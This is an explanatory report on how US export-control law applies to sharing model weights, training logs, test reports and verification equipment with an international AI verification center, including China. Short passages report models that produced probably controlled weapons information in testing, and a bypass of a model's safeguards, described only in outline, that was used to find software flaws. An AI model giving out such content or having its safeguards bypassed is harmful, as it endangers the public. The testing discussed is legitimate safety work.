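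Whether a company keeps information secret does not determine whether sharing it requires an export license. US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can waive that protection but not a license requirement. For example, a company may refuse to reveal its data mix, although a table of percentages for web text, code and books would probably need no license. Another company might be willing to share kernels that reveal details of an unreleased chip but need a license to do so.

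Once a company describes its architecture in a public paper, the architecture is no longer secret or subject to the EAR. An agreement would need to deal with secrecy and licensing separately, because a confidentiality promise from the center does not replace an export license, which in turn does not stop an analyst from passing a file to a competitor.

### ECCN 4E091 and the AI Diffusion Rule

The control list did include model weights for 22 months. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS (2025) published five days before President Biden left office, mainly set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The company's 25-day run in the earlier example would have just reached that threshold.

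The entry did not apply to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, so its scope would have shrunk as open models improved. Excluding open-weight models fitted the EAR's general treatment of published information. It also had a practical basis, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

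The rule also applied to weights produced abroad if a developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to US controls. A company in Malaysia that had never operated in the United States could therefore have needed a US license to send its weights to an international center. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), businesses that rent out computing power would also have had to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign and check whether exporting the resulting weights to their destination would be lawful.

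These controls were never applied in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove it. The Commerce Department argued that it had only described how it would use its enforcement discretion.

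GAO partly disagreed in its decision of May 12, 2026. It found that the planned rescission was too early to review because it was not yet a final action. But it concluded that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, because the refusal was final, applied to everyone, and removed obligations that the Diffusion Rule had created. The decision did not restore enforcement, since GAO has no power to make BIS enforce a regulation. The Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, so a company that sent covered weights to China that summer would have violated it, even though BIS had publicly promised not to enforce it.

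BIS had planned to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule at the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It did so on November 19, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists what BIS removed: the ECCN, the provision on weights produced abroad, the warning sign about training, the license requirement and the definition of model weights. BIS did not replace the control on weights. The new rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so BIS could still revise it.

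### Weights after the repeal

Without 4E091, no entry on the list names the weights of a general-purpose model, so they are most likely EAR99 whichever legal category they belong to. They don't fit neatly into one category because a computer needs them to run the model, so they resemble both operating information and part of a program. Mayer Brown notes that even the Diffusion Rule did not settle whether a model is technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving someone access to weights probably releases technology.

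Since 2022, the US Commerce Control List has covered software "specially designed" or modified to generate certain kinds of intrusion software, which attackers use to get past a computer's defenses. A general model that is good at hacking was not specially designed for it, but if a company retrained a copy to write such programs, the Bureau of Industry and Security could reasonably classify that copy under the entry.

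An EAR99 label also offers less protection than it used to. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer (2026) describes such "is informed" letters as an informal tool for imposing license requirements on particular exporters and products. Anthropic could not exclude foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, the department sent a second letter exempting Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.

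The first letter named no ECCN. It relied on both a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown says basing a worldwide requirement on those grounds is unprecedented. An Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the requirement.

The hardest legal question in that dispute is whether answering a foreign user's prompt exports the model. Harvard Law Review finds this doubtful, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code. A company that sent a snapshot of its weights to an international center would have a weaker defense, because the center would receive the weights themselves. Commerce could therefore stop the transfer by letter far more easily than it could defend its restrictions on chatbot users.

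A restriction outside the EAR may also apply. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might need the White House's agreement before sending weights to the center, even where the EAR required no license.

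### Rerunning an hour of training

The proposal to rerun part of a training run uses nearly all of these files. In the earlier example, the company performed 10²⁶ operations in 25 days, or 600 hours, on 100,000 chips. Suppose it saved a snapshot every hour. After the run, the verifier picks an hour at random and asks for the snapshots from its beginning and end. The verifier loads the first snapshot onto a trusted cluster, trains on the same data in the same order, and checks whether the result matches the second snapshot, allowing for small rounding differences.

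An hour of the original run took 100,000 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about 100 hours to repeat it. One check catches little. If the company had falsified a fraction f of the hours, n random checks would find at least one false hour with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the hours are falsified, a single check has a 10 percent chance of detecting it, and 20 checks have about an 88 percent chance. Those checks would require up to 40 snapshots, each a copy of the unfinished model.

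The table gives the likely status of each input if the company sends it to China or to a center where Chinese analysts can open it.

| Input | Why the verifier needs it | Likely status for China |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | They fix the start and end of the hour | EAR99, unless BIS requires a license by letter |
| Optimizer state (running averages kept during training) | Without it, the rerun would drift away from the original | Same as the snapshots |
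| Training code | It carries out each step | Mostly EAR99; published parts are outside the EAR |
| Training data and its order | They determine how the weights change | Mostly not technology, but may include controlled documents |
| Settings and random seeds | They reproduce the same choices | EAR99 |
| Division of the model among chips | It affects how rounding errors build up | Summary EAR99, full network plan uncertain |
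| Low-level chip code | It reproduces the same calculations | License if it reveals how to design a listed chip |
| Chip activity logs | They connect the work to the declared chips | Depends on how much hardware design they reveal |
| Verdict | It reports match or no match | Outside the EAR |

Inputs that describe hardware are the most likely to need a license under the list. The company would probably worry more about the snapshots and the data, which a competitor could use immediately. If the verifier can accept slightly larger rounding differences, it may be able to rerun the hour on ordinary chips with its own low-level code. The company could then withhold the hardware details, but the verifier would find it harder to tell a rounding error from a small deception.

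Training data may also contain controlled documents that the company doesn't know about, because nobody has read all of it. The company may have bought technical manuals or trained on its own engineering files, and a controlled document remains controlled even in a data set of a trillion words. Personal data can be restricted under rules outside the EAR. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts certain transactions that would give Chinese parties bulk sensitive data about Americans. The verifier needs only the data for the chosen hour, about one six-hundredth of the total, which makes a review more manageable.

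If BIS restored a control like 4E091, it would have to decide how to treat snapshots of a model's weights saved during training. On a literal reading, snapshots from the first two-thirds of a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would fall below the old threshold of 10²⁶, even though someone with enough chips could resume the training and finish the model.

### Test results that contain controlled information

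A test result, such as the company's report that its model solved 41 of 60 biology tasks, is probably not technology, because nobody can make anything with the number. A general account of how the company tests its models, such as how it grades answers or how many attempts it allows, may well be technology but is not required for a listed item. Much of the exchange of testing practices that US officials have discussed with China could consist of this kind of material.

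Including a model's outputs in a report can change the report's status under export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the legal definitions depend on the content of the information, regardless of who or what produced it. If a model correctly describes how to make a listed item, that description can be controlled just as an engineer's would be.

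The Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, worked with a specialist in arms classifications to question publicly available models from four leading US developers. Just Security reports that every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, so the test is better evidence of a legal problem than of how dangerous the answers are.

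Models often learn this material from public sources, and an answer that repeats published information is usually outside the EAR. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that appear in no single source, and giving an answer to one tester does not publish it. The company's reviewers would therefore have to examine the answers individually, which can take an expert hours.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how export controls affect biological testing of AI models. Testers write questions to draw out dangerous knowledge, record the answers and describe how easily someone could defeat the safeguards. The questions, test protocols, transcripts and final report can each contain controlled information. Sharing any of them with a foreign colleague can require a license, even if the model refuses to answer,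 because a detailed enough question may itself be controlled.

Whether biological information needs a license under the EAR depends heavily on the recipient's country. Some of it can be sent without a license to members of the Australia Group, 43 governments and institutions that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. China is not a member. A US company might therefore need a license to send a report to a tester in Beijing but not to one in London.

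Bloomfield and colleagues write that an initial license can take a month or more, while companies often complete their tests in weeks. OpenAI complained to the White House about this in October 2025 and asked for a general authorization for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exception for approved organizations, possibly limited to foreigners from low-risk countries. That limit makes sense for safety testing among allies, but it would almost certainly exclude Chinese analysts. They also mention multiyear licenses, which allow repeated transfers to named recipients. Such a license would suit a center that receives regular reports, if BIS agreed to grant one.

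### Arms and nuclear rules

Test reports can also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. These rules cover weapons, including biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the technical data for designing, making or operating them. Almost any transfer of such data to a foreign person needs the department's approval. Approval is very unlikely for China. Congress suspended arms export licenses for the country after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and although the president can lift the suspension, the department's policy is to deny applications. If one paragraph of a report contains ITAR technical data, the company must remove it before showing the rest to a Chinese analyst.

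Nuclear information has its own rules. Under regulations known as Part 810, the Energy Department must specifically authorize transfers to China of non-public technology for activities such as running reactors or enriching uranium. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine because the information can be classified from the moment someone writes it down, even if the writer is a private person with no access to government files.

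The courts have never fully settled how far the doctrine goes. In 1979 the government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on it. A developer whose language model pieces together a weapon design from public texts is in much the same position as the magazine. A BIS license would not help the developer, since BIS cannot authorize the release of classified nuclear information.

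One practical answer is to let the government do the testing. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for US warheads, to test its models for nuclear risks. Government experts can ask questions and judge answers that would be unsafe for a company to hold. The detailed evidence on nuclear abilities may then exist only in classified form, so other member states of an international center would have to decide whether to trust a US statement that a model passed.

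### Cyber tests and incident reports

A test of hacking ability can produce a list of software flaws and working methods for exploiting them. ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software as well as technology for AI computers, so sharing parts of the test report with China may require a license. But BIS exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from that entry. The exemption covers information exchanged with those responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the repair, but not attack tools.

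The exemption fits an incident channel better than a routine test report. If a US official or company warned a Chinese counterpart about a flaw so that the counterpart could repair it, the message would be close to what BIS had in mind. An international center that only files test reports would have a weaker case because it does not repair anything. Its members could strengthen that case by giving the center a real role in coordinating repairs, but BIS might still reject the argument.

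Incident reports can be sensitive without containing any listed technology. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter to Anthropic reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way to bypass a model's safeguards and could then use it to discover unknown software flaws. Other governments could judge how urgently to respond from a report giving the date, the affected model, the severity and the state of the repair. If the report also included the exact method, its readers could repeat the bypass. That method might be a few ordinary sentences typed into a chat window, which no entry on the control list clearly covers.

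## What counts as an export: inspectors, staff and encrypted data

A network plan that qualifies as controlled technology needs a license only if someone exports it. Under the EAR, showing the plan to a Chinese visitor in Virginia can count as an export to China, even though the plan never leaves the United States. Sending an encrypted copy to Switzerland, however, may not count as an export. The conclusions below about an international center are interpretations of the regulations, not official rulings.

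### From the company to the center to Beijing

BIS defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. If the center is in Switzerland and the company uploads its network plan to a server there, that is an export to Switzerland. If the center then forwards the plan to Beijing, that is a reexport, a transmission from one foreign country to another. The EAR apply to the reexport too, because they cover US-origin items wherever they are. If a ministry in Beijing received the plan under a license and gave it to a Chinese chip company, that would be an in-country transfer, which could need a further license.

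The company carries most of the risk, because international organizations usually have legal immunity and BIS would probably find it difficult to penalize the center. Part 734 treats an item that merely passes through one country as an export to its final destination. The company could argue that the center is a real recipient whose analysts use the plan themselves, but that argument is weak if the agreement entitles China to a copy of every file. BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. A company that has signed up to the reporting system could hardly claim it didn't expect the file to reach Beijing.

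Moving the center to New York would keep the upload from crossing a border, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, and BIS counts international organizations as foreign persons. The regulations treat a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An organization has neither, and the regulations don't settle which country's license rules would apply.

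A New York center would also bring Chinese data under US law. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to exporters' questions, explains that foreign technology is subject to the EAR while it is stored on a US server, even if it is encrypted. A Chinese company that stored its wiring plan at the center might therefore need American permission to get it back.

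### A Chinese inspector in a US data center

Technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. When BIS (2016) adopted this definition, it explained that the inspection must actually reveal technology. A brief look at a machine is not necessarily a release, and neither is a theoretical chance to see technology.

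BIS told one manufacturer that a public tour of its plant is not itself an export, but that technology is released to visitors who learn it from what they see. An inspector who walks the aisles and counts 12,500 servers learns only how many there are, but one who opens a server, follows the cables from port to port and asks an engineer why they run that way could learn much of the network plan. BIS would treat technology shown on a tour as published if the tour were open to everyone, including competitors, but a treaty inspection is not open to everyone.

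The company can reduce the risk by agreeing on the inspector's route, covering port labels and deciding beforehand which questions its engineers will answer. It should also expect the inspector to report everything. BIS gives similar advice to American researchers, who should probably assume that a visiting Chinese scientist will be debriefed about anything of military value.

Even a genuine release might not need a license. BIS controls AI chips for "regional stability", one of several official reasons for adding an item to the control list. In June 2026, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports from the license requirements for AI chips, the computers that contain them and the related technology. Under this text, a company could apparently explain the design of a listed AI chip to a Chinese engineer in California without a license, but would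 need one to email the design to Beijing.

The exclusion removes only the regional stability requirement, so the company has to check whether its information is also controlled for another reason, such as national security. BIS wrote a narrower exclusion for technology used to make chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest design, and releasing that technology to a Chinese national generally requires a license. A company would also need to confirm that the June text is still in force.

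The exclusion also does not cover the inspector's notes. Taking a drawing or photograph home to China is an ordinary export. A company could be liable for its part in the violation if it lets an inspector record controlled technology, knowing that the inspector will take it to Beijing without a required license.

### Why the nationality of staff matters

Suppose BIS has authorized the center in Switzerland to hold the network plan. A Swiss analyst can open the file there without triggering a reexport, but if a Chinese colleague in the same office opens it, the center makes a deemed reexport to China. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an analyst who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

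Section 734.20 describes releases abroad that are not deemed reexports, provided the organization is itself authorized to have the technology. It covers three groups of people:

- nationals of a country to which the technology could go without a license or under a license exception;
- permanent employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, which BIS describes as close military allies, if the release takes place in one of those countries or the United States;
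- permanent employees of other nationalities, if the organization guards against diversion and meets one of several further conditions, such as a security clearance from the host government or a screening program.

For technology that needs a license for China, a Chinese analyst could qualify only through the screening program, which requires a nondisclosure agreement and a check for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries. These contacts include regular travel, a residence, business ties, a salary or continued allegiance. BIS states that nationality alone does not bar anyone, but it presumes that an employee with such contacts is a diversion risk unless it decides otherwise. An engineer who left China twenty years ago and kept few ties might pass. An official on loan from a Beijing ministry almost certainly would not, and an inspector on a three-month contract would not count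 as a permanent employee.

The center would also have to keep its screening records for at least five years and show them to BIS on request. China, and perhaps other members, would probably object to an international organization opening its personnel files to one member's enforcement agency.

A license issued to the center by name could be simpler. According to BIS, a license that allows an organization to receive technology normally also covers its permanent foreign employees, except people barred under US law. The organization screens the employees itself. BIS could add a condition excluding Chinese staff, and for chip designs it probably would. Chinese analysts at the center would then be unable to see licensed data that their colleagues could.

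The center's user accounts need similar care. Export Law Blog describes a case in which the manufacturer Intevac gave a Russian employee a login and password for a server containing hard disk drawings controlled under 3E001. In the charging documents, this counted as a release of the technology. The case arose under the older definition of release, and BIS has since stated that potential access is not enough. But the current rules cover passwords separately, so the center would be safer restricting each account to files its holder may read than trusting analysts not to open the others.

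Deemed exports and deemed reexports involve only technology and source code (the human-readable form of a program), not object code (the compiled form that a computer runs). A Chinese analyst in Switzerland could therefore run a compiled checking program without causing a deemed reexport, although sending that program to China would still be a reexport.

### The encryption carve-out

Since September 2016, under section 734.18(a)(5), sending or storing properly encrypted technology or software abroad has not counted as an export, subject to several conditions. BIS calls this the encryption carve-out.

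The data must be unclassified. A government report on a model's nuclear abilities does not qualify, however well the sender encrypts it.

The encryption must be end to end, meaning the data stay encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient. BIS allows each side a "security boundary", such as a company's internal network, inside which it may decrypt files to scan for viruses. But each boundary must lie within one country, so the company's offices in California and Zurich cannot share one. The company also may not give keys or any other means of decryption to a third party, including a cloud provider that stores the files.

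The cryptography must meet FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or its successors, and follow official guidance on matters such as managing keys. Other methods also qualify if they are at least as effective, but the exporter has to make sure that they are.

Finally, nobody may intentionally store the data in a Country Group D:5 country. An encrypted file can pass through Chinese internet equipment on its way to Switzerland, because BIS does not regard data in transit as stored. Deliberately keeping a backup copy in Hong Kong would break this condition, even if no one there could read it.

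The carve-out covers sending and storing encrypted data, but not reading them. BIS gives the example of a US company that sends encrypted technology to an employee in Britain. The company needs no license if the employee is American, but if the employee is British, access to the technology is a release that needs the same authorization as an export to Britain. The center could receive an encrypted network plan without a license, and a Chinese technician could maintain the disks that hold it, but it would be a release if a Chinese analyst decrypted the plan.

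Under section 734.19, anyone who transfers a decryption key or password knowing that it would result in an unauthorized release of data needs an authorization comparable to the one for the data itself. Section 734.15 separately makes the person who uses the key responsible for the release, and BIS notes that this rule has no knowledge requirement. If a hacker breaks into the center's archive, the hacker is therefore responsible for the release, rather than the company that innocently stored the file.

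The arms regulations have a stricter version of the rule on encrypted data, as a side-by-side comparison on JD Supra shows. The intended recipient must be the original sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorized to receive the data. Giving a foreign person a key that could open the data needs approval even if the sender doesn't know the key will be used. Test reports that contain arms data would have to meet this stricter version.

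### An archive that China cannot open

The simplest use of the carve-out is an encrypted archive in a neutral state. The company encrypts its logs every month, stores them in Switzerland and keeps the only key. This arrangement can meet all the conditions because the EAR allow the sender and the intended recipient to be the same person.

Such an archive would still help with verification. When each file arrives, the center could record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If China later questioned a training declaration, the United States could license analysts to open the files from the relevant month and confirm that the company had not rewritten its logs since depositing them. Until someone opens a file, however, the center knows only that the company deposited something, which might be random numbers. The center would need to open a few files regularly,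 perhaps with BIS-approved analysts, to deter companies from depositing junk.

China could not keep its own encrypted copy under the carve-out. It would have to trust the neutral host not to lose the files and the United States to let them be opened when it mattered.

### Computing an answer without revealing the data

A verification system could also compare a company's logs with its declaration and return only "match" or "no match". The system's status under export controls depends on where it makes the comparison.

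If a sealed computer inside the company's US data center checks the logs, they never leave the country, no foreign person sees them, and only the answer goes abroad. Running the check for China's benefit is not itself an export, since BIS explains that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from certain weapons-related and enforcement rules. This is probably the safest arrangement under US law, but it requires China to trust a machine in the United States.

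Sending encrypted logs to a secure processor at the center is harder to classify. The processor would decrypt the logs inside the chip and delete them after the comparison. The company could argue that nobody receives a release because nobody can see the data. But the data would be unencrypted while in Switzerland, and the processor would need a key. BIS could conclude that the company had sent the center both the technology and the means of reading it, which would make the transfer an export to Switzerland. A company would want an answer from BIS before relying on this design.

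Homomorphic encryption avoids decryption abroad because it allows a computer to work on numbers that remain encrypted. As a simplified example, suppose two sites used 40 and 35 units of compute. The company adds a secret number to each, 1,000 to the first and 2,000 to the second, and sends the center 1,040 and 2,035. The center adds them to get 3,075. The company then subtracts the 3,000 it added and announces a total of 75, without the center ever seeing either site's figure.

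Real schemes are far more elaborate, and they also need a mathematical proof that the company decrypted the answer honestly. Since the key stays in the United States, they fit the carve-out well if the company can show that the encryption is as strong as the approved kind. They are much slower than ordinary computing, so it is realistic to use them to add up declarations but not to repeat 100,000 chip-hours of training.

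### Splitting the key

The parties could instead divide the key so that no one can open the archive alone. In a method called secret sharing, the key is a point on a line. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a random number, 5, and uses the line y = 7 + 5x. It gives the center the value at x = 1, which is 12, and gives China the value at x = 2, which is 17. Countless lines pass through either point, so neither value reveals the key. Together they do, because 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides partial clues.)

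This split would probably not qualify for the carve-out. China and the center could combine their shares without anyone else's consent, so the company has given third parties the means of decryption. If the split instead used a curve that takes three points to reconstruct, the US government could hold the third share, and the two foreign parties could not read the files even together.

Under that design, China's share of the key is probably not by itself "access information", which BIS defines as information that allows access to encrypted technology in unencrypted form. Transferring the share would not result in an unauthorized release as long as the US holder waited for a license. BIS could still object that a third of the key is part of the means of decryption, and no published rule specifies how many parts a company may give away.

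The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If any three of five holders can open the archive, the company must check every possible group of three, and a single group without an American holder is enough to create an export-control problem. Always requiring a US share would give the United States a veto over opening files. China might accept that if the agreement counted a refusal to open a disputed file against the United States.

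### The status of the answer

An answer does not take on the export classification of the data used to produce it. "No match" is not technology, even if the computer had to read a controlled network plan to reach that result. But an error report explaining that the declared run was impossible because of how certain circuits on the chip share memory might contain the details the system was built to protect.

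Yes-or-no answers that are harmless individually can also reveal confidential information when combined. An analyst who could choose the questions might find a confidential chip setting by repeatedly asking whether it lies in the upper half of the remaining range. Twenty answers can single out one value among 2²⁰, or about a million. BIS could reasonably treat the full set of answers as a disclosure of the setting. A system that answers one fixed question a month gives at most 12 answers a year, and the company's lawyers can review the question once.

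Some centers would want to share longer studies with their members. A study written abroad that mixes controlled US technology with foreign technology can fall outside the EAR if the US part makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if the study is bound for one of a few countries such as Iran. BIS first requires a one-time report and allows 30 days for objections. Putting a market value on one company's wiring plan in a 200-page study would be awkward, and leaving the plan out would be easier.

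The EAR also apply to some foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of US technology. For AI chips, the product must itself be a listed item, such as a chip or the technology for making one, and a compliance verdict is neither.

### Sending the verification equipment to China

Each side would want similar equipment in the other's data centers. The sensors, network taps, trusted clusters and tamper-proof server enclosures that Baker and colleagues propose are goods, which the encryption carve-out does not cover. Even an encrypted laptop is an export when someone takes it abroad, whether or not the files on it count as one.

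| Equipment or material | Likely status for China | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters and similar sensors | Mostly EAR99 | Precision, and whether the device encrypts data |
| Tamper-proof enclosures | Mostly EAR99 | Whether they contain cryptographic hardware |
| Network taps that encrypt their records | May need a license | The type of product and the government user |
| Trusted cluster of advanced AI chips | License | The chips meet 3A090 |
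| Published checking software | Outside the EAR | Encryption code must meet extra conditions |
| AI chip designs, for a backdoor search | License | Development technology under 3E001 |

The trusted cluster is the clearest case, and its location and operator both matter. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports BIS guidance that advanced chips need a license even outside China if they are for an organization that has its headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A cluster in Switzerland run by the center would therefore be easier to supply than one run by a Chinese state laboratory. For work inside China, the parties could build the cluster from chips already there, if both sides could satisfy themselves that nobody had tampered with them.

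Encryption products have their own entries, chiefly 5A002 for equipment, 5D002 for software and 5E002 for technology. These mainly concern keeping data secret, so a power meter that only signs its readings to prove their origin may well fall outside them, but a tap that records traffic between chips would have to encrypt what it stores. License Exception ENC allows many encryption exports without an individual license, but some of its terms are stricter for government users. BIS includes international governmental organizations in that group, so the center and a Chinese ministry would both count as government users.

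The definition of export is also broader for software under the encryption controls. Putting such software on a server that people abroad can reach can count as an export unless the owner takes adequate precautions, and so can giving it to a foreign embassy in Washington. Publishing the software often takes it outside these controls, because published encryption source code is outside the EAR once it meets BIS's additional conditions, and so is the matching object code.

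Publication would also help with trust. Baker and colleagues want "highly vetted, open-source" designs for security hardware, since neither side will install a device it can't examine. American and Chinese engineers could develop a common design under the EAR's exclusion for standards work. The exclusion covers EAR99 technology and certain cryptographic technology if the resulting standard is meant to be published. It does not cover AI chip designs, and a finished device still needs its own classification when someone ships it.

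Security features inside AI chips are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues expect them to give the most precise view of what a chip is doing, but China would first have to make sure that an American chip contains no backdoor that falsifies its logs. They list several research tasks, including comparing a scan of a chip's physical layout with its design files. If Chinese engineers made that comparison in Beijing, the chip company would have to send them some of its most strictly controlled information. An external tap with a published design would reveal less about the chip, and the tap's makers could let both governments take it apart.

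## Controls that depend on the recipient and the use

A Chinese university can buy some American network taps without a license, but the seller may need one if the same tap is going to an army base or into a large enough AI cluster. These rules are in part 744 of the EAR, and several of them cover information as well as goods, including information classified only as EAR99. A training configuration that a company could send to one office in Beijing without a license can therefore need one if it goes to another office there. BIS has not said how it would treat an international center, so the applications below are interpretations of the text.

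| Rule | What triggers it | Items covered for China | Does it reach information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.23, supercomputers | Use in a supercomputer in China | Certain chips, computers, assemblies and components | No |
| 744.23, chip factories | Use in making chips at an advanced Chinese plant | Everything subject to the EAR | Yes, even EAR99 |
| 744.24, remote computing | Use in a data center that serves Chinese companies | Advanced AI chips and computers, related software and technology | Yes, if listed |
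| 744.21, military | Military use or user | Items in a separate supplement | A few kinds, none about AI hardware |
| 744.22, military intelligence | Military-intelligence use or user | Everything subject to the EAR | Yes, even EAR99 |
| Entity List | A listed body takes part | Usually everything subject to the EAR | Yes, even EAR99 |
| 744.6, US persons | Support for certain weapons or for military intelligence | Services, and items outside the EAR | Yes, as part of the support |

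### How few chips make a supercomputer

BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision (64-bit) or 200 petaflops of single-precision (32-bit) computing capacity within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. When BIS introduced the definition in October 2022, fewer than ten machines on the public ranking of the world's fastest computers passed the double-precision threshold.

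Nvidia's datasheet lists the H200's peak double-precision performance as 67 teraflops (0.067 petaflops). Reaching 100 petaflops takes 100 ÷ 0.067, or about 1,493 chips, which would fill 187 eight-chip servers, or 47 racks of four servers each. In its note to the definition, BIS assumes that each rack takes up 104 cubic feet, so the permitted space holds 400 racks.

Newer AI chips can be much slower in double precision because training uses shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300 reaches about 1.25 teraflops in double precision, so it would take 80,000 of them to pass the first limit. But it reaches about 75 teraflops in single precision, so 2,667 chips pass the second. A cluster that passes either limit is a supercomputer, and the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples has many times the computing power needed to qualify.

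As it stood in February 2025, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* applied the supercomputer paragraph only to goods, and only if the supercomputer was in, or on its way to, China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That paragraph did not cover a monitoring report on an American cluster, because the report is not a good and the cluster is not in or bound for any of those places.

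The paragraph could, however, stop American verification equipment from entering Chinese data centers. It covers components under ECCN 5A992, an entry for less sensitive encryption equipment that normally needs no license for China. A network tap in that entry would need a license if the seller knew it would become part of a cluster of 1,500 H200s. No license exception applies, and BIS presumes it will deny applications. When a foreign product outside the US rules does the same job, BIS instead decides case by case. The parties might then find it easier to buy the foreign product, such as a Swiss or Chinese tap. The paragraph's list of goods does not include an ordinary EAR99 power meter.

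### Chip factories and remote computing

Another paragraph of 744.23 does cover information, because it applies to any "item" subject to the EAR, a term that includes goods, software and technology. It requires a license if the exporter knows that someone will use the item to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node" chips. These include processors made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a finer one.

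Suppose an American chip designer sends the center a guide to estimating factory output, with advice on which defects to look for. The guide may be only EAR99, but the designer still needs a license if it knows that the Chinese member will pass the guide to an advanced plant, which would use it to produce more working chips. For listed chip-making technology, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the plant will use the technology to make chips, even if it does not know whether the plant makes advanced ones.

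The same section can restrict Chinese companies' own data. Some Chinese chip designs are subject to the EAR because their designers used American technology. Read literally, the section could require a Chinese company to get US government permission before sending the production files for such a chip to a center in Switzerland. BIS wrote the relevant paragraph with foreign chip factories in mind, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask for written assurance that it does not apply to inspections.

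Section 744.24 contains the November 2026 limit on remote computing for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, across one site or several linked ones. The trusted cluster for rerunning an hour of training would have 1,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each, or 16 million in total. If the center used this cluster to check Chinese training runs, BIS could say that the center was providing computing power "to or for" Chinese companies. The center could answer that the companies receive only a verdict. It could also stay under the threshold by using 700 chips, with a combined TPP of 11.2 million, but the rerun would then take about 143 hours instead of 100.

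Section 744.24 also covers software and technology associated with the chips. A network plan that counts as listed technology could therefore need a license if the recipient will use it to build such a data center, even for a country where the plan would not otherwise need one.

### Military and intelligence recipients

For China, the military rule, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers only the items listed in a supplement. Its definition of a military end user is broad and includes the armed forces, the national police, most government intelligence bodies and anyone whose work is intended to support military items. CustomsMobile's *List of Items Subject to the Military End Use or End User*, a copy of the supplement from August 2026, includes fairly ordinary computers and the 5A992 equipment mentioned above. The few kinds of technology it lists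 relate to things such as oscilloscopes, aircraft and ships. It does not list monitoring data about AI chips, clusters or models.

However, BIS can tell a company by letter that it needs a license for any item that might be diverted to a Chinese military use. For Russia and Belarus, the rule already covers everything subject to the EAR, so many more files would fall under it if Russia joined the center.

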